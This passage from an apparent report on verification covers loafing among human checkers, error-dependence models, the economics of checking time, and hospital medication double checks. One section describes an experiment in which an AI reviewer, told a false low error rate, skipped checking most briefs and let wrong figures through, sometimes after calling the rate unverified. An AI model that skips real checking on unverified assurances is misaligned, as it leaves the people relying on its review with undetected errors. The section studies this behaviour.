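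Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), however, higher financial stakes made people with AI advice more accurate because they overrode it more often. Bonuses may therefore help in some settings, but not reliably.

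### Three causes that look alike

Suppose the department head signs the briefing after thirty seconds. She may be putting in less effort because others are checking too. She may have good reason to trust the analyst, whose figures have held up for years. Or she may try to judge the growth rate, but seeing the figure of 31% has already shaped her idea of what is plausible. Psychologists call this last effect anchoring, and a verdict can cause it as well as a number. All three would lead to the same quick signature, but they need different remedies.

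*Redundant Automation Monitoring* provides the clearest evidence for reduced effort. The pairs all had the same job and differed only in whether they expected individual feedback. Expecting it brought people's checking back to the level of people working alone. Distrust of their partners can't explain this, because the feedback gave them no new reason for it. Anchoring on the machine's diagnoses can't explain it either, because everyone saw those.

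The effect of trust is harder to isolate. In a document-checking experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), which Cymek summarises, second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker had been highly reliable. They did not cut back after a less reliable one. If people slackened just because they shared a task, they should have done so in both cases. Cutting back after a good checker can also be sensible, because if the first person finds 95 of 100 errors, five remain, compared with 50 if the first person finds half. But theories of social loafing also predict that people will try less hard when a capable partner makes their own work seem unnecessary, so this experiment can't fully separate trust from social loafing.

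Trust seems to respond to evidence. In another study that Cymek describes, some inspectors of a copper component were told that the first inspector was highly experienced, while others were told only that there was a first inspector. The first inspector found 66% of the flaws. Both groups could see what he or she had missed, and they performed equally well. The department head has no such evidence about the analyst, because she would have to open the sources to find the errors.

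The best test of anchoring changes only the order in which people see things. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and a set of user reviews before reporting their attitude toward a product and their intention to buy it. The summary influenced them more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence whichever came first. Differences in effort or in the summary's quality cannot easily explain this, since everyone received the same material. However, participants were forming opinions about products, so there was no correct answer to find.

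*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer to professional checking. Pathology experts made estimates on their own and then again with advice from an AI system. On average, their final answers were about halfway between their own estimate and the machine's, whether the advice was better or worse than their first estimate. The advice appeared to have more influence under time pressure. A reasonable person might also move halfway after hearing a second opinion, so the study measures the advice's influence but not how much of it was anchoring.

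When second checkers in Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiment could see their partner's verdicts, all three causes were present. They shared the job, learned that their partner was reliable, and saw the partner's answer before giving their own. Hiding the verdicts removed both the anchor and the evidence that the partner was reliable. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that visible verdicts can reduce checking, but much weaker evidence about why they do.

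### What students in short sessions cannot show

Nearly all the participants in the 2016 Berlin plant study were students, as were all those in the circuit-board study. They worked for an hour or two, beside strangers or a machine they had not used before, for course credit or a small payment. They also knew researchers were recording them, which tends to reduce loafing. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the circuit-board study's senior author, Linda Onnasch, says that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. If she is right, these laboratory studies underestimate the problem.

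Professionals such as pharmacists and lawyers may also do better than students, because they have training, a licence to lose and clients whom a mistake could harm. But they work within hierarchies, and interviews with hospital staff suggest that people checking medicines sometimes defer to senior colleagues. Two students who have never met have no such hierarchy between them, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a junior nurse checks a consultant's dose. Liu and Wu did recruit physicians, but the physicians worked online on written cases, with 24 in each group.

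Errors were also far more common in the laboratory than in much real inspection work. A tenth of the mammogram-like images contained a target, whereas breast screening finds about three to five cancers per thousand cases. A checker who finds nothing for weeks has much longer to conclude that the check is unnecessary, and a one-afternoon experiment cannot show what happens to their attention.

The evidence was also easy to reach in these experiments. It was two clicks away in the simulated plant and on the same screen in the emissions task. None of the experiments tested a third or fourth reader who, like the department head, would have to ask a colleague where the number came from before checking it.

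## How much checking pays, and what several checks are worth together

The department head signed the heat pump briefing partly because two people had already worked on it. Two earlier readers would be good protection if both had checked the figures and their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose three people check a document in turn, and each misses 30% of the errors that reach them. The first leaves 30% of the errors, the second leaves 9%, and the third leaves 2.7%. This is the product rule, under which the share of errors that escape every check is the individual miss rates multiplied together:

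0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

The rule holds only if a checker is no more likely to miss an error that a colleague missed than any other error. Statisticians call this independence. Working separately doesn't guarantee it, because three people in separate rooms can all miss the same error if it is hard to spot.

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people missed 18% of wrong-digit errors and 69% of errors that broke the written rules. If a document contains equal numbers of each, one such checker misses 43.5% overall, and the product rule predicts that three will miss 8%. But applying the rule to each type separately gives 0.6% for the wrong digits and 33% for the rule errors, or about 17% overall, so three checkers would miss twice as many errors as the first calculation predicts, even if they never spoke to one another.

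The rule also assumes that people check as well alongside others as they do alone, which the Berlin experiments give reason to doubt. If two people each check less carefully and so miss 55% of errors, together they miss about 30%, the same as one person who misses 30% working alone.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long had to estimate how much a check is worth. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, consider a Person A who does a task and a Person B who checks it. If both have the same error rate and their errors are independent, the chance that A makes an error and B misses it is the square of that rate. They call this situation "most unusual". They also think B is unlikely to miss everything A gets wrong, so the usual case lies between these extremes.

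Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), divides that range into five levels. Each level has a formula for the chance that a checker misses an error the previous checker missed. The formula starts from P, the checker's miss rate without any dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates the formulas from the final 1983 edition of the handbook. The last two columns below apply these formulas to three checkers in a row.

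| Dependence | Chance of a miss after a miss | Same chance when P = 30% | All three miss, P = 30% | All three miss, P = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 30% | 2.7% | 0.0001% |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 33.5% | 3.4% | 0.004% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 40% | 4.8% | 0.02% |
| High | (1 + P)/2 | 65% | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% | 1% |

These figures assume that each checker depends only on the one immediately before, a simplification that Swain and Guttmann also make.

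Each formula is a weighted average of P and 1, where 1 is a certain miss. The certain miss has a weight of 5% under low dependence, 14.3% under moderate dependence and 50% under high dependence. Even under low dependence, then, the second checker misses at least 5% of what the first one missed, however good the second checker is. Dependence therefore raises the joint miss rate proportionally more when the checkers are good. With three checkers, low dependence raises the joint miss rate by a quarter if each misses 30%, but multiplies it by 35 if each misses 1%. An estimate of "one in a million" from multiplying three 1% miss rates depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

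Swain and Guttmann describe two sources of dependence. One person's failure can directly change the next person's task, or a common influence, such as a shared expectation, can affect both people. The heat pump briefing had both sources. The team leader cut the references, which made the department head's check harder, and 31% looked plausible to both of them. A newer model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concentrates on the first source, where one failed action changes the context of the next.

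Yang and Park report that the THERP weights had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. In the handbook's companion guide, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) acknowledge that most of the handbook's error rates are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. They tell analysts to use better data where they can find it.

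Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from the errors of student operators on a reactor simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions range from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate". But each estimate rests on only one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed, and a pair with no such trial would have scored zero. The students were also carrying out successive steps of their own work, which may be quite unlike checking a colleague's. By the same measure, the mixture of easy and hard errors in the emissions example has a weight of about 26%, even though the checkers have no contact. The table shows how much dependence could matter, but nobody has established which row fits an office.

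### How long one person should check

The product rule takes each person's miss rate as given, although people can lower theirs by checking for longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much longer is worthwhile by treating a check as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here e is about 2.718, and κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an existing error. Each extra minute of checking adds less than the one before, so someone who checks for κ minutes finds 63% of errors, and doubling the time raises this to 86%.

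Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error. Repairing an error the checker finds takes R minutes, while a missed one costs c minutes later on, often for somebody else. Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. At the start of a check, each minute has a chance of about q/κ of finding one, so it saves q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile only if that is more than the minute it takes, which means that q has to exceed a threshold:

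q† = κ/(c − R)

Above the threshold, the checker should continue until the next minute saves only a minute. The best checking time is then:

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Lijo uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error wastes ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best check lasts about 12 minutes and finds roughly 92% of the errors, leaving about 0.85% of drafts wrong. Checking, repairs and time lost to missed errors then add up to an average of 18 minutes per draft, compared with 60 if nobody checks.

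Another minute of checking stops being worthwhile once the share of drafts still wrong falls to the threshold of 0.85%. People who stop there leave the same share wrong whether the AI model that wrote the drafts makes errors in 2% of them or 30%. Only the best checking time changes, from about 4 minutes to 18. A better model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and people can reasonably stop checking.

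Making errors easier to find improves accuracy. If κ falls from five minutes to one, the best check takes 4 minutes and leaves 0.17% of drafts wrong. In a relay chain, κ usually rises, because later readers are further from the source. When κ reaches 59 minutes, checking no longer saves time overall at a 10% error rate, even though a missed error still wastes ten hours. It may therefore be sensible for a late reader not to check, and the organisation can't count on her to make up for a check the analyst skipped.

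All of this depends on the checker knowing the error rate. If she believes it is 1% when it is really 10%, she checks for less than a minute and 8.5% of drafts go out wrong. She saves about 12 minutes of her own time per draft, but the total time rises by 33 minutes when we include the time other people spend dealing with the errors. If she instead overestimates the rate tenfold and expects every draft to be wrong, she wastes only 7 minutes.

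To justify not checking, she would need evidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. Lijo calculates that 95% confidence would require 352 consecutive drafts of the same kind, all checked and found to have no errors. The team leader's trust in the analyst could rest on such a record only if somebody had checked her earlier briefings against their sources.

### Two people who each rely on the other

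Lijo's model has a single checker. The two-link extension below is an illustration using the same numbers, not a result from the paper.

Suppose the second reader believes that the first has done the full 12-minute check. She then expects only 0.85% of the drafts to be wrong, which is exactly the threshold, so her best checking time is zero. The first reader can reason the same way. If he expects her to do a full check, he expects her to catch nearly all the errors he might find, so his best time is also zero. Each calculation is correct given what that reader believes about the other, but neither reader checks, and 10% of the drafts go out wrong.

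| What the two readers do | Total checking time | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One does a full check and the other relies on it | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| Both check fully, as if each were alone | 25 minutes | 0.07% |
| Each assumes the other has checked | 0 minutes | 10% |

The second full check takes 12 minutes and saves fewer than five on average, assuming the two readers' misses are independent. It would make sense if a missed error wasted much more than ten hours. With the figures used here, it is better for one person to check and for both to know who that is.

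A little doubt would also help. If the second reader thought there was a 10% chance that the first had skipped the check, she would expect 1.8% of drafts to be wrong and would spend nearly 4 minutes on each. If the first reader really had skipped it, her check would cut the share of drafts that go out with errors from 10% to 4.8%.

Suppose instead that she knows nobody else has checked, but a missed error takes only 60 minutes of her time, because other people lose the remaining 540. Her personal threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. That equals the error rate, so no check would save her time overall. Her employer would still want the 12-minute check. Expecting individual feedback gave people more to lose personally from a missed error, which may partly explain why it restored their effort in the Berlin plant experiments.

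### An AI reviewer with a false track record

Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received one-page briefs with nine figures from company filings, and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in 12 of the 40 briefs, or 30%.

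When the reviewer was given the true rate, it checked every brief and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40 briefs, and nine briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it opened a line that exposed the error, so all nine errors got through because it had not opened such a line.

A warning made little difference. In another version, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer described the 3% error rate as unverified and then checked nothing. A warning like this removes a reason for trust but doesn't supply another error rate, so the reviewer may have kept using 3%.

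The experiment supports the general prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse, but not the formula for checking time, which predicts that checking increases gradually as errors become more common. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing. Lijo had also written the costs into the reviewer's instructions, and at a 3% error rate those costs favour not checking, so the result partly shows that the reviewer could work out the better option from the numbers it was given. He states that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people, who seldom know any of these numbers.

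Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task they had picked because OpenAI's GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, but Lijo notes that people with little at stake would also have checked little, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

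### Paying the first person for care

If the analyst loses too little when she misses an error, her employer could pay her for careful work. But other people have usually revised the document before anyone judges it. In *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, Ye (2026) asks which record of the process should decide whether the analyst gets a bonus.

In Ye's model, the analyst reports one of two answers, and nobody can see how hard she worked. In the numerical example, effort raises the chance that her report is right from 55% to 65%. Each reviewer then sees the previous person's answer and some new evidence, and gives their own answer. Preservation is the chance that the final answer is correct if the analyst's report was correct, and repair is the chance that it is correct if her report was wrong.

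A bonus encourages effort only as far as effort raises the analyst's chance of getting it. That increase depends on what the employer pays for:

- for a correct final report, gain from effort × (preservation − repair)
- for agreement between the first and last reports, gain from effort × (preservation + repair − 1)

If reviewers repair most mistakes, the final report will probably be right whether or not the analyst was careful, so paying her for a correct outcome gives her little reason to be careful. Agreement becomes more informative, because reviewers would probably have corrected a wrong first report. If both differences are positive, agreement is the better basis for a bonus once reviewers repair at least 50% of mistakes.

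In the example, one reviewer repairs 31% of wrong reports, two repair 45% and three repair 53%, so the better choice switches at three reviewers. With one reviewer, effort raises the chance of a correct final report by 5.7 points and the chance of agreement by 1.8 points. With ten reviewers, it raises the chance of a correct final report by 0.7 points and the chance of agreement by 4.5 points.

When reviewers copy the first report, as they did with the 31%, preservation is 100% and repair is zero. The first and last reports then always agree, so a bonus for agreement gives the analyst no reason to be careful. An employer could easily make the mistake of rewarding agreement, because seeing that a document passed review unchanged takes seconds, while finding out whether it was right takes much longer. It is better to record both the first report and the correct answer, because comparing them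 preserves the full 10-point gain whatever the reviewers do. The employer can do this for only a sample of reports, but if it checked one in ten, the bonus would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

Ye's reviewers have no stake in the analyst's bonus, and they get fresh evidence without effort. Real colleagues may hesitate to make a correction that costs a friend money, and, in Lijo's terms, they must also decide whether looking for evidence is worth their time. If they decide it isn't, repair falls towards zero and a bonus for agreement stops working.

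### Where the assumptions fail

In Lijo's formula, the detection rate approaches 100% as checking time increases. That can't be true of a plausibility read, in which the checker never consults the source, and it may not be true of a source check either. Some people in the emissions experiment missed errors that broke the written rules, and more time would probably have helped them little. With checkers like them, the calculated 12 minutes would leave far more than 0.85% of drafts wrong.

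In other tasks, a check can be complete, as in Lijo's briefs, where nine lookups covered everything. When Lijo simulated other detection curves, the logarithmic rule for checking time no longer held, but misplaced trust never made the work both faster and more accurate. That general finding is a safer guide for an organisation than any exact number of minutes.

The model also allows at most one error per draft, assumes that repairs always work, and leaves out false alarms. The 18-minute average therefore excludes time wasted on repairs when a checker rejects correct figures.

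The hardest assumption to meet is that the checker knows the error rate. The department head did not know a machine had written the briefing, so she would probably have used the rate she remembered from the analyst's own work. An organisation could measure the real rate by checking a random sample of finished documents against their sources. Counting complaints would give too low a figure, because a client who copies the 31% into a board paper has no reason to complain.

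## Double checks and handoffs in hospitals

In a double check, one of the most common checks in hospitals, a second nurse confirms a medicine before the patient gets it. Researchers have measured how many errors get past this check. Westbrook (2026) uses such a study in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* to argue that hospitals should stop requiring most double checks.

### Five thousand doses at a children's hospital

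In 2016, Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Trained observers recorded the drug, the amount and how the nurses checked each dose, but had no access to the patients' medication charts. A reviewer later compared the record of every dose with the patient's chart, without knowing whether two nurses had checked the dose.

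Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses (69%). Each nurse had to verify the order, the calculation and the prepared medicine without hearing any details from the other. The policy explained this in detail, with a flow chart. Observers saw an independent double check for 36 of these doses (1%). For another 3,296 (92.5%), the check was primed, meaning that one nurse had shared details with the other. The remaining 231 doses got an incomplete double check or none. A manager who counted second signatures would have concluded that nurses nearly always followed the policy.

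The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses that two nurses had checked, and 71 per 100 where the double check was incomplete or missing. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules, except timing errors. Most errors were minor, but Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* reports that 11% to 13% had moderate to serious potential for harm, with or without a double check.

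After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower odds to 21% higher. The study rules out a large benefit from double checks as these nurses performed them, but not a modest one. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence would have helped.

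For another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, policy let nurses choose whether to request a double check. They requested one for 416. Double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so priming alone can't explain why the compulsory ones achieved so little. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. More careful nurses may also ask more often. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, and those doing two things at once were less likely to.

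Each double check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours a day, not counting the time nurses spent looking for someone to do the check.

Earlier research had given hospitals little reason to expect a large benefit from double checking. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 investigated whether double checks affected harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so it is unclear which kind most of the studies examined.

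### What two nurses miss together

In a simulation, researchers can watch every step of a double check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing medicines were still present when two nurses did their double check, and the nurses caught none of them. In 14 cases they checked the step that contained the error but did not notice it, and in the other 15 they did not check that step. Closer attention might have caught the first 14, but catching the rest would have required a more complete check.

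Incomplete checks seem to be common. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid painkillers, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a proper double check. Only 48% checked the dose, the item checked most often. According to Zhao and colleagues, the main reasons nurses give for not following double-check rules are interruptions, crowded rooms, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the medicine carries little risk.

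A second nurse can still make a large difference when the error is easy to see. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checking in a simulated case of sepsis. ISMP reports that double checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong dose only from 9% to 33%. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading its label, but to spot a wrong dose she has to calculate the right one from the patient's weight. In some pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern that she might have followed up if she had been working alone, but the second nurse wrongly reassured her.

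ISMP distinguishes random slips from errors caused by a confusing label or a badly designed screen. A colleague who repeats a nurse's calculation will rarely make the same arithmetic slip, but she may well misread the same label or screen, even if she checks independently. A second person therefore gives hospitals the least protection against errors built into their equipment.

The wording of a checklist also affects how many errors a second check finds. In a 2010 simulation that ISMP cites, nurses with a general checklist, which left them to work out what to compare, found 15% of wrong-patient errors. Nurses whose checklist told them to verify the patient's identifiers found 80%.

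### A unit that dropped the rule

The children's intensive-care unit at Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan ran at least four projects in five years to get nurses to follow the double-check rule, but none noticeably changed the error rate (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021, *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety*). When a nurse scanned a listed medicine, the hospital's software locked the computer until a colleague signed.

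Finding that colleague took 7.5 minutes on average and up to 32 minutes. Recording the check then took five to nine minutes of clicking through pages. The lock guaranteed a signature, but it also gave both nurses a reason to rush the check. After another error in 2019, a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with one another, led a review of the practice. The unit then let one nurse check most of the listed medicines alone, though she could still ask a colleague questions.

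In the first year after the switch to single checks, errors with these medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. The longer evaluation by Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) covered 37,968 doses over 40 months and found no significant difference in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. It therefore detected no harm from the change, but it did not confirm the early impression that single checks made the unit safer. A double check had taken 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.9. The share of nurses who supported single checking rose from 59% to 94%.

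The evaluation relied on staff to notice and report errors. The Sydney observers found errors in a far larger share of doses. They used a broader definition, but much of what they recorded would probably never have reached an incident reporting system. Removing the second nurse also removes a possible reporter, so reports may fall even if nurses make just as many errors, and a small rise in errors could go unseen. Deaths and length of stay don't depend on reporting, but a modest change in medication errors would hardly affect either.

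The hospital also had other safeguards. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) suggests that computers were probably calculating the doses and that barcode scanning was often equivalent to a double check. Dropping the rule could be riskier on a ward where nurses still calculate doses by hand. The unit kept its separate procedures for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition, so its experience gives no evidence about those.

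### When the second check really is independent

In both hospitals, most of the checks researchers evaluated differed from the one the policy described. Westbrook's team therefore ran a randomised simulation, published in March 2026, in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals did the independent check properly. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses gave medicines both checking alone and double-checking independently, in random order. Across 1,160 doses, there were 640 opportunities to detect an error.

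Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and independent double checks found 77.7%. After adjustment, the improvement was 11%, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 21%. The table also shows the detection rate expected from two solo checks under the product rule, where an error counts as found if either nurse finds it.

| Nurses | One nurse alone | Independent double check | Two solo checks with unrelated misses |
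|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

If the trial scored pairs in the same way, the pairs missed about twice as many errors as the product rule predicts, 22.3% against 11.4%. The THERP formula for high dependence gives almost exactly the same rate for two checkers who each miss a third of the errors. The nurses had worked separately, so hearing each other's answers can't explain the extra misses. Some errors may have been hard for everyone, and some nurses may have tried less hard because they were in a pair.

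The trial offers direct evidence of reduced effort among the less experienced nurses, who detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Their solo rate was 73%, so the first nurse would have found roughly 58% of errors, and the second would have added only nine percentage points. This rough estimate shows how two people can find no more errors than one. In the Berlin experiments on sequential checking, by contrast, only second checkers who saw their partner's verdicts reduced their effort. Hiding the first nurse's answer from the second would not prevent the first from making less effort when she knows a colleague will check after her.

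Experienced nurses gained 26% from the independent check and came close to the product rule's prediction. They had more room to improve because they found fewer errors alone than junior nurses did. Perhaps years of giving medicines safely had made their solo checks quicker and more habitual, but the detection rates can't confirm that. The comparison with the prediction is also less exact in the lower two rows, because it assumes both nurses in a pair had similar experience.

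The independent check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. If one set in ten contains an error, experienced nurses double-checking 100 sets would catch about two more errors and spend roughly 500 more minutes, or more than four hours for each extra error caught. Most hospitals would think that worthwhile to catch a tenfold overdose of insulin, but few would for a vitamin given an hour late.

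### How far hospitals should cut back

Westbrook makes a strong case against double checks as nurses usually perform them. The checks take a lot of time and are almost never independent, and the Sydney wards that required them had no fewer errors. Patients may also wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics while a nurse looks for a colleague. Westbrook estimates that Australian hospitals spend about $5 million a day on the practice.

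Her argument is weaker against independent checks by experienced nurses, who missed 37% of errors alone and 18% with a colleague. She acknowledges this gain but replies that nurses overwhelmingly considered such checks unfeasible on busy wards. The Sydney figure of 1% supports their view. A hospital that gives up primed checks therefore loses little, because the better check is in its policy but rarely done. But this reasoning assumes that wards keep their present staff and rules. It doesn't show that a hospital should avoid independent checks for the few medicines where it could make time for them.

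She writes in her article that nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This appears to describe each nurse's own performance, since pairs together did better than nurses working alone. A hospital manager who read only that sentence might wrongly think the second nurse made detection worse overall.

ISMP defends double checks, but it too wants far fewer of them. It opposes requiring them for every child or every high-risk medicine, and would keep them for steps where a second person adds something. A barcode scanner is better at confirming that the drug, dose and patient match the order, whereas a second nurse may be better at noticing that someone has programmed a pump wrongly or connected it to the wrong line. ISMP also cites studies in which second checks found 95% of errors, but those came from pharmacy work, and Konwinski and colleagues object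 that none of the research ISMP relied on took place on a nursing unit.

In one of ISMP's examples, a hospital checks one part of a chemotherapy order repeatedly but may miss another. Doctors base some chemotherapy doses on the patient's body surface area. The prescriber calculates it, the electronic record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it, and several pharmacists check it independently. But perhaps nobody verifies that the drug belongs to this cycle and day of treatment. Asking a nurse to recalculate the surface area would add a signature but would not check the cycle or day.

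Hospitals in two countries are preparing to test fewer checks. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned 12-month study of six services in three English hospital trusts. The services will remove the requirement for a second signature from their software and make a careful single check the default. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can ask a colleague about one specific element, such as a difficult calculation, and do the rest of the check themselves. This resembles the optional checks that were associated with fewer errors in Sydney. Researchers will watch nurses give medicines before and after the change, which should reveal errors that nobody reports. The study has no randomised control group because it is meant to prepare for a larger trial.

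Westbrook has $5 million for a similar programme in ten Australian hospitals. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* already describes the change as safe for children, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The Michigan evaluation relied on reported errors, and the Sydney study compared nurses who double-checked with those who had not followed the rule. Neither randomly assigned wards to single checking. The English study will exclude cancer wards, so it will not show what hospitals should do about chemotherapy.

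### How one tablet became 39

The nurse who gave the best-known computer-assisted overdose in an American hospital thought of asking a second nurse about it, but no second nurse was involved. In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections was in the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He had come for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He was due to take one tablet of Septra, an antibiotic, but staff gave him 38½, which most accounts round to 39.

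Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the hospital, investigated the case for his book *The Digital Doctor*. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says staff had been waiting for a digital system to prevent this sort of error, but that the system helped cause it.

The error began on the order screen. In Wachter's account, the doctor wanted a single tablet of 160 milligrams, and a pharmacist had asked her to enter that amount because it matched the tablets in stock. She typed 160, but the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software multiplied the number by the boy's weight, about 38.6 kilograms, and produced an order for more than 6,000 milligrams. The multiplication was correct, but the software had no record of the dose she intended and could not check the result against it.

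The software compared the dose with normal limits and displayed a warning. The doctor clicked past it. She had entered the number the pharmacist asked for, and the software gave many warnings that didn't matter. MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015), an outline of Wachter's articles on the case, describes alerts as so common that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore them. When a warning appears on many harmless orders, it is weak evidence that any one order is dangerous.

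The order then went back to the pharmacist, who also approved it despite a warning. He was in the best position to catch the error because he knew the intended dose and had the order in front of him. Comparing the total with one tablet would have taken seconds. But he expected an order with 160 in it and received one. He trusted that the doctor had carried out his request, which she had relied on when she placed the order.

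The approved order went to a $7 million robot that selected, sealed and barcoded medicines for the wards. It packed 38½ tablets, as the order specified. Nicholas Carr, a writer on automation, quotes a passage by Wachter on his blog Rough Type in which the pharmacist explains that the hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the robot's work because it was so accurate. Technicians sorted the packages by location and put them in a bin.

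The robot packed orders accurately, but the pharmacist's old check of the packages had also let a person see the order in physical form. Carr thinks a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed the problem. That is hard to prove, since a pharmacist had just approved the same dose on a screen. Still, half a dozen rings of tablets for one patient look much stranger than a four-digit number of milligrams.

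According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), the dose seemed like a lot to the nurse, who had worked at the hospital for ten months. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Then she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the display showed 39 as the intended dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, unwrapped the tablets and gave them to him. Hours later he had a major seizure, but he survived.

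The scanner had confirmed that the package and the dose matched the order, but it could not check whether the order itself was right, which was what the nurse wanted to know. The robot and the scanner both relied on the order, so their agreement gave her no more evidence about the dose than the order alone. To check the order, she needed something that did not depend on it. She could have looked up the usual dose in a drug reference, or called the doctor to ask how many tablets were intended, preferably without mentioning the 39.

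Her doubt was the best evidence anyone in the chain had, and it didn't reach anyone outside the room. The doctor and the pharmacist had each relied on the other, and both machines had repeated the order. But all four appeared to support it, and to question it she would have had to interrupt a busy senior colleague.

### A nurse who went back to an older record

Patient Safety Solutions describes a similar error with insulin. A doctor ordered 100 units instead of 10. The nurse scanned the medicine and the patient's wristband, the computer confirmed the patient, drug, dose and route, and she gave the injection. The amount still bothered her afterwards, so she drew blood to measure the patient's glucose and gave him sugar. The test confirmed that his glucose was low, and his outpatient records showed that he normally took 10 units.

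Those records were useful because they predated the mistaken order. Another printout of the order, or a second nurse scanning the same syringe, would have confirmed 100 units again. The nurse also knew what to look for because she doubted one particular number. If she had opened the outpatient records before the injection, she could have prevented the overdose instead of treating it.

A second nurse who checks only that the syringe matches the order would have missed both errors. The Sydney reviewer might also have missed them, because he or she counted an error when a dose departed from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's rules. A nurse who gave a wrongly ordered dose as written could therefore have been counted as correct. The Sydney comparison shows how well nurses carried out orders, but it is much weaker evidence of whether double checks catch a doctor's mistake.

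### When a language model writes the first version

In San Francisco and in the insulin case, a person typed the wrong amount and machines repeated it. Hospitals now use language models to draft notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients, so the first error can come from the machine, and the person who signs is supposed to catch it. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, doctors sent patients AI-drafted messages that contained errors. A patient who receives such a message sees a doctor's name on it and usually cannot check it against the record.

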